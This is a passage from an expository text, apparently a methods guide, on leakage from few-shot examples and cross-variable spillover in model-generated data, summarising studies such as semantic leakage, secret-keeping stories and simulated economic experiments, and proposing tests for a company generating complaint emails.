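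Examples do seem to add variety. Lorandi and Belz measured the share of two-word sequences in the outputs that were unique. In the sentiment task, two examples raised it from 33% to 42% for Falcon and from 32% to 42% for Llama 2. Some of the extra variety may be noise, since control got worse at the same time. So did fluency, which they measured with a score called SLOR:

$$\text{SLOR}(S) = \frac{\ln p_M(S) - \ln p_u(S)}{|S|}$$

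Here $p_M(S)$ is the probability that a language model gives to the sentence $S$, $p_u(S)$ is the product of its tokens' individual probabilities, and $|S|$ is its length. Subtracting the second term keeps rare words from lowering a sentence's score. With examples in the prompt, Falcon's score fell from 12.7 to 11.6 and Llama 2's from 12.9 to 12.6.

When a variable has a short list of values, the company can control the mix itself. If a program draws the tone for each email in the wanted proportions and the prompt asks for only that tone, the mix will be right as long as adherence is high for every tone. Unlisted properties, such as how customers open their emails or how often they mention a receipt number, still depend on the model. To check those, the company would have to compare a batch of outputs with real emails.

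## Leakage from the examples into the output

An email about the desk lamp can be one line long, sound angry and mention the cracked base, passing the checks described so far, and still take much of its content from the four examples in the prompt. This becomes a problem across a batch of emails. If forty customers have all "spent two evenings" doing something, the company is testing its software on fewer different complaints than it thinks.

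Four faults can produce such an email, and they need different remedies. The table illustrates them with the garden-hose example, in which a customer spends two evenings standing in a puddle.

| Fault | What the lamp email might contain | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Copied wording or answer | "I have now spent two evenings propping up your lamp" | A sentence in the hose example |
| Reused name or topic | The customer adds that the hose leaks too | The subject of the hose example |
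| Unrelated association | The base cracked when the cellar flooded | The idea of water, in words that no example contains |
| Recited training text | A paragraph of a real shop's returns policy | The model's training data |

A text search can catch the first two. The third leaves no shared words to search for, and the fourth does not come from the prompt.

### Copied wording and answers

*In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) uses the term "copy bias" for models that copy words from the examples and miss the underlying task. Researchers have seen this often enough to design tests around it, but they seldom measure how often it happens. In *CME-SpectrumBench*, Wong, Tennyson and colleagues (2026) mostly gave models three simulated spectra from physics experiments with the correct answer for each, then asked about a new one. In preliminary tests, models sometimes repeated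 an example's answer, so the researchers made sure that the correct answer never matched an example's. This keeps copied answers from being marked correct, but it doesn't prevent copying, and the researchers don't report how often it occurred.

Li and Yuan (2024), in *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators*, had four models write test cases for Python functions, each pairing an input with the output the function should return. The problem descriptions usually contain a few test cases, which Li and Yuan deleted from all 203 problems because models may "plagiarize" them. They don't report how often models do this. Half of their runs included a worked example of the task itself. On the easier problems, the example raised the share of correct test cases from 52% to 67% for CodeLlama and from 66% to 74% for GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 stayed at about 84%.

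If an example in the prompt is a test case for the same function, it is already a finished answer, and a model can score by copying it. A worked example of the task is safer because it mainly shows what an answer looks like. The company's examples are of this second kind as long as none of them has both the same product and the same problem as the new record.

Some models copy from the examples more than others. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built prompts in which a nearby example suggested one answer and the prompt as a whole implied another. About a third of their 17 models preferred the copied answer, a few were undecided, and the rest preferred the answer implied by the whole prompt. The models in this last group were also more accurate. Larger models also seem to copy less. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that when all the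 examples share one answer, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 tends to repeat it, which is the fixation on labels described earlier, and the 32-billion-parameter version does so less.

### Leakage and quality

The clearest figures on copying from a prompt concern notes rather than examples. In *IdeaAnchor*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen3-8B to write research proposals for use as training data. The prompt contained summaries of earlier papers and privileged notes, which explained how the papers fit together and listed criteria for a good proposal. The proposals had to benefit from the notes without referring to them, because the model trained on the proposals would not have the notes.

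One study compared seven prompt designs on 50 outputs each. An output leaked if it quoted the notes or referred to them, for example with "the rubric says". Another model judged how many of the criteria each proposal met.

| How the prompt presents the notes | Outputs that leaked | Share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| As plain text, with no precautions | 50 of 50 | 0.836 |
| As the model's own expertise | 0 | 1.000 |
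| As qualities of a good proposal | 2 | 1.000 |
| Only after a first draft, for revision | 2 (false alarms) | 1.000 |
| Through stages of exploring, reflecting and refining | 2 (false alarms) | 0.955 |
| As weights for each kind of criterion | 1 | 0.701 |
| As single keywords | 0 | 0.522 |

The false alarms used the word "criterion" in its ordinary sense. With 50 outputs, even a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of several percent.

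Reducing leakage did not by itself lower quality, because the best designs met more criteria than the plain prompt. Quality fell when the prompt withheld information, as with the keywords and the weights. However, the criteria came from the notes, so a proposal that reworded the notes without citing them would score well on both measures. The test therefore shows that a prompt can stop a model from citing its notes, but not that the content of the notes stayed out of the output, which is what matters for the company's examples. If the company reduced each example email to a few keywords, the model would have little to copy but also little to learn about how customers write.

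### Associations that nobody requested

Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, named the third fault semantic leakage: a word in the prompt influences the answer although it has no logical bearing on it. GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". A prompt about a man who likes koalas produced eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food.

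To measure this, they paired each test prompt with a control prompt that lacked the concept, such as "His favorite food is". A program then scored how similar each of the two outputs was in meaning to the concept ("koalas"). If $s_i^{\text{test}}$ and $s_i^{\text{control}}$ are the two similarities for pair $i$, then

$$\text{Leak-Rate} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = \begin{cases} 1 & s_i^{\text{test}} > s_i^{\text{control}} \\ 0.5 & s_i^{\text{test}} = s_i^{\text{control}} \\ 0 & s_i^{\text{test}} < s_i^{\text{control}} \end{cases}$$

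A model that ignores the concept scores 50%, because either output is equally likely to be the closer one by chance.

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 test prompts on topics such as colours, animals, food, songs and jobs, and ran them on 13 GPT and Llama models at up to four temperatures. Every model scored well above 50% on all three of their similarity measures. In each of the five Llama pairs, the instruction-tuned model leaked more than its base version. The table gives the results for one measure, BERTScore.

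| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 76.3% |

All the differences except the one for Llama 2 13B are statistically significant. Gonen and colleagues suspect that tuning rewards specific answers over generic ones, and a specific answer may take its details from the prompt. The effect of temperature may also help explain the differences, since the Llama models leaked most at temperature zero. Instruction tuning, like a low temperature, tends to concentrate probability on a few answers, which would favour the strongest association in the prompt.

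To check the automatic measures, two native English speakers who did not know the study's purpose judged which output in each pair was closer to the concept, or answered "neither". They read 109 pairs from each of two models. For Llama 3 70B Instruct, their judgments gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, compared with 71% to 77% from the automatic measures. The two people agreed fairly well with each other (rank correlation 0.68) but less well with the automatic score (0.39), so that score is better for comparing models than for judging a single output.

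A Leak-Rate of 66.7% means that about a third of the outputs leaked, not two thirds, if the rest split evenly. When a share $\lambda$ of outputs leak, the rate is $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/2$, which gives $\lambda \approx 33\%$. Gonen and colleagues chose concepts with strong associations, so an ordinary prompt probably leaks less often.

### Replications and replies

*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) repeated the test on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found leakage at every size. The smallest model had the lowest rate in three of four comparisons, but partly because it ignored its context. For example, it continued with a tree in the yard whatever colour the house in the prompt was. A low rate can therefore reflect a less capable model. Smilga also criticizes the measure for counting reasonable repetition as leakage, such as mentioning "a green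 house" after a sentence that says the house is painted green.

Tone can leak as well as meaning. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, put an irrelevant happy or unhappy sentence before an unfinished sentence, as in "I lost my keys on the way here. Her passion is". In small Llama and Qwen models, the completion usually moved toward the mood of the extra sentence, and bad moods generally carried over more than good ones. Instruction tuning lowered the leakage rate in the two larger Llama models on hand-written prompts but raised it on automatically assembled ones. The 2024 finding that tuned models leak more may therefore not extend to tone.

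In a few-shot prompt, a concept that leaks into the output usually describes someone else, such as the customer in another example. Chen, West and Gonen (*Guilt by Association*, 2026) tested this case with prompts like "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. So leakage does not depend on the model building a picture of one character.

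A concept can affect the output even if the prompt doesn't attribute it to anyone. When someone in the prompt walked past a flower shop, or came across another thing stereotyped as female, the share of answers that called the person female rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all the concepts, such encounters had 73% of the effect of taking part, such as by shopping at the flower shop. Similarly, if the company asks for signed emails, a hardware example could change the mix of men's and women's names, even in emails about other products. However, the tested prompts were only a sentence or two long, and a prompt with four varied examples may dilute the influence of each.

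### Telling a model to keep something out

The obvious remedy is to tell the model not to use the material. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) tested this on models from 2025 and early 2026. A model received a secret word and wrote a short story. The same model then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that went with a given word, so random guessing would score 50%. One version of the instruction told the model not to mention or hint at the word, and a stronger version told it to avoid all associated themes, images and word choices.

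| Model | "Do not mention or hint" | "Avoid all associations" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

No story contained the secret word. Under the first instruction, five models wrote about its theme, so that "violin" produced a story about an old stringed instrument with an amber glow. Under the second, most avoided the theme or wrote about its opposite. When the secret was "patience", Opus described a man smashing plates and driving too fast. Guessing accuracy far below 50% also reveals the secret, since a reader can reverse the guess. Under the stronger instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret was "lighthouse".

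The weaker instruction helped some models. It lowered the scores of Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet by 20 to 27 points, from near 100% without any request for secrecy, but made no difference to Opus. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which banning a concept largely removed its name from the output, but the text stayed closer in meaning to the concept than text from prompts that never mentioned it.

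Leakage depends heavily on the kind of writing. Short jokes did not reveal the word, because models tended to tell stock jokes, and Opus told the same one for 11 of the 15 words. Most models also kept the word from showing in five-paragraph essays, which are about as long as the stories but have a fixed plan. A story leaves the setting, characters and events open, and a stray word in the prompt can influence each of those choices. The percentages do not carry over to the company's emails, because the words were secrets rather than examples, and drawing attention to a word may increase its influence. But an email probably has more room for leakage when the prompt leaves its details open than when a record fixes them.

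### Leakage measured in bits

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, measured how much an output reveals about a number that the prompt tells the model to protect. They trained a decoder, a second model that reads the outputs and assigns a probability to each possible digit. If $q_j(d_j)$ is the probability it gives to the true digit in position $j$, the remaining uncertainty about an $N$-digit number is

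$$H = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q_j(d_j)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many secret numbers. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A two-digit number has 100 possible values, so a decoder that learns nothing is left with $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits, and a perfect decoder with zero. In the best case for the decoder, it was left with 0.54 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.06 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.62 for GPT-5.4 nano. The outputs of Gemini had therefore revealed about 6.1 bits and those of GPT-5.4 nano almost none.

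Requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, and open-ended requests leaked almost nothing. Fairoze and colleagues explain this by suppression, meaning that the model prints the protected number less often than chance:

$$\text{suppression} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{10^{-N}}$$

Here $P(\text{secret})$ is the fraction of the $N$-digit numbers printed by the model that are the protected number. Suppose a model must protect 47 and prints 500 two-digit numbers, choosing each of the other 99 with equal probability. Each of those 99 has about a $(98/99)^{500} \approx 0.6\%$ chance of never appearing, so on average fewer than one of them is missing, and the absence of 47 reveals that it is the protected number. A poem contains few numbers, so the absence of 47 from it does not reveal the secret. Real models do not choose numbers with equal probability, so the decoder needs training.

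This also fits the stories. A hidden number leaks through a list of numbers, and a hidden theme leaks through a story, because both outputs contain many choices of the same kind as the hidden material.

Other numbers in the same prompt, which the model had not been told to protect, stayed at chance. Across the eight models, stronger suppression went with more leakage (a rank correlation of 0.95), although most of that correlation comes from the gap between two models that hardly leaked and the other six. On Opus, longer warnings produced more leakage than shorter ones. If the company wants the invented order numbers to look random, it should therefore not list an example's order number as forbidden. A program can draw the numbers instead.

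### Recited training text

Output that looks copied from the prompt may come from the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave base models a few solved test questions and a new one, then let them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write the next questions of the same published test, in order and with the correct answers. These questions were not in the prompt, so the model was reciting its training data. The study counted a match only if the whole question and its answer matched the published test, and it excluded everything already in the prompt. In one case the model reproduced a typing error from the original.

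If a suspicious passage in a generated email also appears in the prompt, it probably came from the examples. Otherwise, the company can search for it on the web, where a long exact match or a shared mistake suggests that the model memorised the text. Short stock phrases such as "I would like a refund" are not evidence of copying, because any customer might write them. Changing the examples may make the model less likely to recite memorised text but cannot remove that text from the model, so a program should reject emails that contain it.

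### Finding leakage

The first test compares each email with each example. Let $G(t)$ be the set of five-word runs in a text $t$. The overlap of output $y$ with example email $y_i$ is

$$o_i = \frac{|G(y) \cap G(y_i)|}{|G(y)|}$$

The lamp email "I have now spent two evenings propping up your lamp because the base is cracked" has 15 words and so 11 five-word runs. It shares two of them with the hose example, an overlap of 18%. Real customers share phrases too, so the company should also compute the email's overlap with a few emails that were never in the prompt. Only overlap above that baseline suggests copying. A search for names, dates and products from the examples catches the second fault, and it works best if those details are unusual.

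To catch associations, the company can change one example and regenerate:

1. Generate 100 emails with the original prompt.
2. Replace the hose example with another angry email of similar length, say about a toaster, and keep the records, the order and the temperature the same.
3. Generate 100 more, and compare how often the two batches mention water.

If water appears in 12 emails of the first batch and 3 of the second, the difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. Detecting smaller effects takes more emails. Gonen and colleagues used the same comparison of test and control, but here it is applied to a whole example.

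If the company doesn't know which theme to look for, it can give a second model the hose example with one email from each batch and ask which email came from a prompt containing that example, as Holtzman and West did with secret words. It should ask twice, with the emails in reverse order the second time, because DeepSeek picked the first story 76% of the time in their tests when they used only one order. A result well below 50% also counts as leakage.

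Another check is whether the model uses the examples' content at all. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) shuffles the labels among the examples and records the copy rate, the share of answers that equal the last example's label. If the copy rate is high and shuffling does not change the results, the model is following the examples' format and the last label and making little use of the rest. For emails, the equivalent is to swap the example emails between records and measure how much the output overlaps with the last example.

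### Reducing it

Rotating the examples has not been tested directly, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose the company writes 40 examples and draws four at random for each email. The hose example then appears in a tenth of the prompts, so its puddle can appear in at most about a tenth as many emails as before. The total borrowing may stay the same, but it is no longer concentrated on four customers. Holtzman and West's decoy test offers indirect support, since the influence moved to another word instead of disappearing. When the prompt told the model to focus on a second word, Llama 4's score for the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, and the decoy leaked at 71%.

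Evidence is mixed on whether telling a model to differ from the examples reduces leakage. *ISACL* (2025) includes a few-shot story prompt that asks for a completion "without copying the examples", but that does not show the instruction works. Köprü and colleagues added an instruction to ignore irrelevant information and found no consistent change across six models. Holtzman and West's results suggest that a mild ban reduces leakage in some models and that a forceful one makes the text conspicuously avoid the theme. Telling the model what to write probably works better than telling it what to avoid. For example, a program could add to each record the season, the place of purchase and how the damage happened, leaving fewer details for the model to fill in from the examples.

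Position may matter too. In one of Holtzman and West's comparisons, all five models scored higher when the secret was in the user's message than in the system prompt (94% versus 78% for DeepSeek). If examples behave like secret words, this is another reason, besides Cobbina and Zhou's results, to put the examples in the system prompt.

No direct evidence shows that placeholders reduce leakage. A placeholder such as [PRODUCT] or [MONTH] removes a detail the model could copy, but the model may print the brackets, and the examples stop looking like real emails. The keyword design in *IdeaAnchor* is a reason not to strip out too much. The company could use placeholders only for names, dates and order numbers, keep the sentences otherwise intact, and have a program reject any email that contains a bracket.

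## Changing one variable while holding the others fixed

The company now wants to know whether its helpdesk software marks angry emails as urgent more often than polite ones. It generates an angry and a polite email for each record and compares how the software sorts them. Every email has the right product, problem and tone, but the comparison can still mislead. The record lists only a cracked lamp base, so the model makes up the rest. In the polite email the lamp wobbles a little, and in the angry one it has fallen over and scorched the carpet. The prompts didn't specify a worse problem for the angry email, but people who write angry complaints often have more to complain about, and the model has learned from their text.

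Let $t$ be the tone and $s$ the severity of the problem. The share of emails that the software marks as urgent is then

$$P(\text{urgent} \mid t) = \sum_s P(\text{urgent} \mid t, s)\, P(s \mid t)$$

Suppose the software ignores tone and marks 80% of serious problems and 20% of minor ones as urgent. If 60% of the angry emails and 20% of the polite ones describe a serious problem, it marks 56% of the angry emails and 32% of the polite ones as urgent. The company would conclude that anger adds 24 percentage points, even though tone has no effect. A fair comparison needs the same mix of severities, $P(s)$, for both tones.

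This spillover also occurs when a model rewrites an existing text. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B was asked to make a text more formal but easier to read. It used longer words, which made the text more formal but also harder to read. After further training, the model still used longer words but made up for them with shorter sentences. In *C3TG* (2025), a prompted model rewrote three stories to match target strengths for four attributes. The results were fluent, but each missed at least one target. Both are hand-picked cases in papers that propose a remedy, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

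### The price of a soft drink

Economists and market researchers have begun to use language models in place of human participants in experiments, and the fullest account of the problem comes from this work. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, first posted in 2023, asked GPT-4o mini to act as a customer in a grocery store. They tested 40 products, such as Coca-Cola and paper towels, at 11 prices from zero to twice the regular price, running each prompt 50 times and recording how often the simulated customer bought the product.

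Gui and Toubia also surveyed about 1,000 people in the United States with a similar question. People bought less as the price rose, as economists would expect. The model's demand curve was shaped like an upside-down U, so at low prices a higher price led to more purchases. The curve kept this shape when they left out the price of zero, which may be rare in a model's training text.

To find out why, they had the model fill in details that the prompt had left blank. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing brand, and a later expiry date. These guesses make sense for real shopping data, because a high price often means an expensive store. But they ruin an experiment, because raising today's price cannot change what a customer paid last month.

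Gui and Toubia argue that the prompt is ambiguous. "The product is priced at \$8" may mean that an experimenter set the price to \$8 or that it happens to be \$8. With $Y$ for the purchase and $D$ for the price, the two readings ask for different quantities:

$$P(Y \mid do(D)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(Y \mid D)$$

The $do$ marks a value that someone sets from outside, regardless of everything else. If one prompt stands for two questions with different correct answers, no model, however capable, can answer both correctly. A better model might still reliably choose the experimenter's reading, but the argument does explain why a model trained mostly on records of ordinary life would tend to choose the other reading. In the company's prompt, "Tone: angry" could likewise mean that a program assigned the tone or that this customer happens to be angry, presumably for a reason.

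### Adding detail

One remedy is to specify the details in the prompt so that the model cannot guess them. Gui and Toubia gave the model 500 invented customers per product, each with an age, income, household size and other traits, and kept the customers the same at every price. The demand curve improved but still did not match the human one.

The researchers then fixed the price of a competing drink at \$8.26, the regular price of the Coca-Cola. The simulated customers now bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost \$8.26 or less and never when it cost more. Real shoppers don't all know or care what the other brand costs. Stating the competing price stopped the model from guessing it, but the simulated customers then chose only by comparing the two prices. Psychologists call this focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever a question mentions.

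Gui and Toubia also added facts about real people in stages and compared the model's predictions with those people's answers. The error below is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of purchases, so 0.225 means 22.5 percentage points.

| Facts in the prompt | Number of facts | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 14 | 0.225 |
| Plus how freely the person spends money | 15 | 0.097 |
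| Plus two measures of impatience | 17 | 0.099 |
| Plus attitude to risk | 18 | 0.141 |
| Plus attitude to losses, financial literacy and skill with numbers | 21 | 0.171 |
| Plus three measures of habits in spending and choosing | 24 | 0.184 |
| Plus attitude to the environment | 25 | 0.203 |
| Plus five personality traits | 30 | 0.193 |

Adding one relevant fact more than halved the error, but most later additions raised it again. Gui and Toubia suggest focalism as the cause. But they added the facts in only one order, so the table does not show whether the error rose because there were more facts or because of which facts they added. Even with all 30, the error was lower than with demographics alone. For the email prompt, the results favour fixing the few details that affect urgency, such as the damage, and leaving out the customer's age and hobbies.

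### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to describe the experiment in the prompt. Researchers usually hide an experiment's design from human participants, because participants who know it might try to give the answers they think the researchers want. The new prompt told the model that the price was drawn at random from a given range and that the customer saw only one price and did not know about the draw. This reduced the error by 1% to more than 60% in GPT models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, including reasoning models.

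Part of the gain may come from a change in the model's role, because the old prompt made it a customer and the new one made it an expert in predicting customer behaviour. Gui and Toubia changed this role and added the description of the experiment at the same time, so their comparison does not show how much the description contributed. For GPT-4o mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still large. The company could adapt the idea by adding a line such as "A program picks the tone at random, so it has nothing to do with how serious the problem is." This would be easy to try, but nobody has tested it on generated emails.

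### Horton's reply

Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, had already run into a missing detail of this kind. GPT-3 had to hire one of two dishwashers, one with a year's experience. When the prompt left out the typical wage of \$12 an hour, the model chose on experience first and wages only second, so Horton added the typical wage.

In a 2026 version of the paper, Horton, Filippas and Manning address Gui and Toubia's objection with a new experiment, in which 43 models chose between applicants with or without a minimum wage of \$15. The minimum wage raised the hired worker's pay by \$1.31 an hour when the prompt did not give a typical wage and by \$1.98 when it did. Their explanation is that a model that isn't told a typical wage may infer one from what the applicants ask for, which the minimum wage raises.

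Horton and his co-authors reply that a human manager would probably do the same. The experimenters still assign the minimum wage at random, so its effect on the choice is real. On this view, the open question is whether the result holds in other settings (external validity), a question every laboratory experiment faces.

The reply works for guesses that people would also make, but not for facts that human participants bring with them, such as what they paid last month, which an experimenter cannot change by showing them a new price. Zhicheng Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, therefore lists the problem as a threat to internal validity, which concerns whether the intended change caused the effect, and names it "background-reconstruction confounding". The distinction matters little for the company, because the scorched carpet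 is in the email and the software will react to it.

### Negative controls

In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) from Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University argue that simulated experiments should count as observational studies unless researchers show otherwise. In an observational study, researchers record what happens without assigning anyone to a condition, so the groups they compare may differ from the start. Simulated groups can also differ in this way, because two simulated users with the same description can become different people after reading different messages.

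To detect this, Lin and colleagues borrow the negative control outcome from medical statistics. It is a measurement that the treatment cannot affect but that would differ if the two groups were made up of different people. In one experiment, the prompt gave a simulated person's age and sex, then a statement that border security should be a high priority or, in the other version, a low one. Lin and colleagues then asked about the person's race and citizenship, which reading a statement cannot change. They compared the answers under the two statements using total variation distance, which is 0 when each answer is equally common under both.

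This distance is above zero even when nothing has changed, because small samples differ by chance. Lin and colleagues ran 30 trials per person and statement with most models. At that sample size, chance alone gives an average distance of about 0.10 for a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers. They ran only five trials with Gemini 3 Flash, which raises the figure to about 0.25, so their results are more reliable for the other models than for Gemini.

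Lin and colleagues tested six models, including Gemma 4 31B and two versions of Qwen3 30B. In the survey, the answers to the control questions differed substantially between the two statements. In another test, simulated users discussed a book or film with an assistant that praised or criticized it, and the size of the difference varied a lot between models. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 4B showed very little difference on films. They suggest that weaker models are worse at inferring who would have such a conversation. But Gemma 3 4B also had the largest difference in the survey, so using a weak model does not guarantee a clean comparison.

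Some of their controls, such as political ideology and priorities like gun violence, are imperfect because a persuasive statement could change a real person's answers about them. Race and citizenship are safer. For the emails, the best control is a fact that comes before the customer's mood, such as when they bought the lamp.

Their repair works in rounds:

1. Run both conditions and ask each simulated person for further details, such as income or religion.
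2. For each person, pick one answer at random from the two conditions together.
3. Add that answer to the person's description in both conditions.
4. Run the experiment again and repeat until the control answers match closely enough.

Drawing from both conditions keeps the added detail from favouring either one. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the differences larger in several models, though they eventually shrank. Religion and questions about the topic reduced them. In the conversations, adding detail worked for many models but hardly at all for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effect of the statement or conversation also changed in the early rounds and then settled, which suggests that the hidden differences had distorted it.

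However, the topic questions may remove part of the effect that the experiment is meant to measure. One asks whether the borders are currently secure. Reading a statement about border security may change a person's answer, and writing the same answer into both versions would erase that change. The added details should be ones that affect the outcome but that the treatment cannot change.

### Declaring a variable neutral

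A writer might tell the model that the other variables don't matter instead of choosing a value for each. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* with personas, short descriptions of a person for the model to imitate. A persona either liked or avoided risk, and the model chose between a bright orange phone case and a grey one for that person. Without any mention of colour, changing the attitude to risk also changed the choice of case. The same kind of association linked a liking for yellow to a job driving a school bus.

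Ren and colleagues then added either a definite colour preference or a statement that the person had none. If the person has no preference, changing only their attitude to risk should not change how often they choose each case, even if the split is uneven. They counted a shift when the total variation distance between the two splits was above 0.15. For this test and similar ones, such as the effect of patience on a preferred sound, the table gives the lowest and highest results among five models with 9 to 32 billion parameters.

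| Unrelated preference in the prompt | Shifted, 477 generated scenarios | Shifted, 160 newly written questions |
|---|---|---|
| A definite preference | 0–3.6% | 0–0.3% |
| No preference | 37.7–76.3% | 51–81% |

The 477 scenarios reuse only 40 question texts, so the newly written questions are the better evidence, and they showed the same pattern. The gap also depends on the pair of variables. When the choice was between red and blue of equal brightness, two models hardly shifted, while two others shifted on more than four-fifths of the questions.

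The models did register the statement of neutrality. In 515 of 800 tests on the new questions, a model shifted its choices even though it correctly reported at least 90% of the time that the person had no preference. Asking a model whether it understood an instruction is therefore a poor way to check whether the model followed it.

Such shifts can distort the result an experimenter cares about. In one test, simulated investors chose between a steady and a volatile fund. The prompt gave them no colour preference and stated that the brochure colours were random. Changing the investors' attitude to risk changed the share choosing the volatile fund by 95 percentage points when that fund had the vivid brochure, but by only 69.5 points when the steady fund had it. These figures are averages over five models, two of which showed almost no gap.

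Ren and colleagues traced the shift to the point where the model compares the answer options and looks back at the persona's attitude to risk. Blocking the model from looking back reduced the shift by 72% to 88%, but also stopped it from using the attitude to risk where it should matter. A definite preference outweighs the effect of looking back without preventing it. Telling the model to keep other preferences fixed, forbidding it to infer anything from the attitude to risk, and adding a long life story did not reliably work.

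Giving a fixed variable a definite value can also affect the rest of the output. In Qwen3-32B, stating a preference for the muted option in such pairs cut the effect of the main variable to 82% of its usual size, and across several models, people who liked muted colours also took fewer risks at work. In the company's prompt, "Damage: a hairline crack, and the lamp still works" should hold severity steady better than "the seriousness of the problem does not depend on tone", but it may also make the angry emails a little less angry. Ren and colleagues forced a choice between two options, whereas a model writing an email can leave a detail out, so the percentages may be lower for emails.

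### What worked examples add

Most of this evidence comes from prompts that steer with instructions and personas rather than worked examples. Ren and colleagues ran one relevant test of examples, using prompts that left the unrelated preference unstated. The model's choices still shifted when the examples were balanced, showing no link between the two preferences. When the examples showed the opposite of the model's usual link, the shift changed accordingly. Examples can add or redirect spillover, but balanced examples do not remove what the model learned in training.

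By that standard, the company's four examples are badly chosen. The polite customers have a kettle lid that won't shut and a clock that runs fast. The angry ones have two left shoes, which nobody can wear, and a hose that leaves them standing in a puddle. The examples themselves teach the model that anger goes with a worse problem. A better set shows the same complaint in both tones, like the matched pairs that Xu and colleagues used as examples, and fixes the damage in a line of its own:

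```
Product: garden hose
Problem: it leaks at the tap
Damage: a small puddle on the patio
Tone: polite
Email: Hello, my new hose leaks where it joins the tap and has left a small puddle on the patio. Could you send me a new fitting?

Product: garden hose
Problem: it leaks at the tap
Damage: a small puddle on the patio
Tone: angry
Email: A brand-new hose, and it leaks where it joins the tap! I have a small puddle on my patio and no patience left. Send me a new fitting.
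```

Few studies directly measure spillover in few-shot generation, where changing one variable also changes another. Lorandi and Belz scored whether sentiment and topic were each correct, but not whether changing one affected the other. Fränken and colleagues did not report how often GPT-4 confused means with side effects. BigToM has the cleanest pairs in the few-shot literature, in which a program swaps a single sentence.

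When a program cannot make the swap, a model can edit a finished text. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses a prompt to make counterfactual pairs, which are two texts that differ in one fact. The source texts state most facts about a person in separate short clauses. Its prompt includes an instruction to change only the clause that states the chosen fact and leave the rest unchanged, along with small sample edits, such as changing "a gay man" to "a gay woman". This method suits facts stated in one place. Changing an email's tone from polite to angry alters nearly every sentence, so the result needs checking.

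### A test for spillover

The company can check its own emails in an afternoon:

1. Take 100 records and generate a polite and an angry email from each, with the same prompt apart from the Tone line.
2. List what should not change, such as the severity of the damage, the customer's losses, the date of purchase and the length of the email.
3. Have one person or model reduce each email to a plain line of facts, such as "base cracked, lamp fell, carpet burned". Have a second rate those lines without seeing the emails, because an angry email can make the same damage seem worse.
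4. Generate another 100 emails with a harmless rewording, such as "courteous" for "polite", and rate them in the same way.
5. Check that tone itself still differs as much as it should, since a model that ignored the Tone line would pass every other check.

The fourth step follows *Compared to What?* (2026), which points out that a model's output may change whenever the prompt does, even if the meaning stays the same. A difference between the angry and polite emails is evidence of spillover only if it is clearly larger than the difference between emails prompted with "polite" and with "courteous".

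Suppose 34 of the angry emails and 18 of the polite ones describe serious damage. Because the emails come in pairs, the uncertainty depends on the records where the two disagree. If only the angry email is serious in $b = 22$ of the $n = 100$ records, and only the polite one in $c = 6$, then the difference and its standard error are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} = 0.16, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.05$$

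The difference is about three times its standard error. If the courteous emails differ from the polite ones by only three points, the angrier tone has very probably made the problems worse. With ten variables to check, the usual 5% threshold gives roughly a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so the company should repeat the test on new records for any variable that seems to have changed.

If severity does change, a program can pick the damage from a list for each record and put the same line in both versions. Varying the damage from record to record keeps the whole batch from describing one kind of crack. The company should then run the test again, because the new line may weaken the angry tone or shift the spillover to another detail, such as how much the customer says the lamp cost.

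## Drift over long outputs and long sessions

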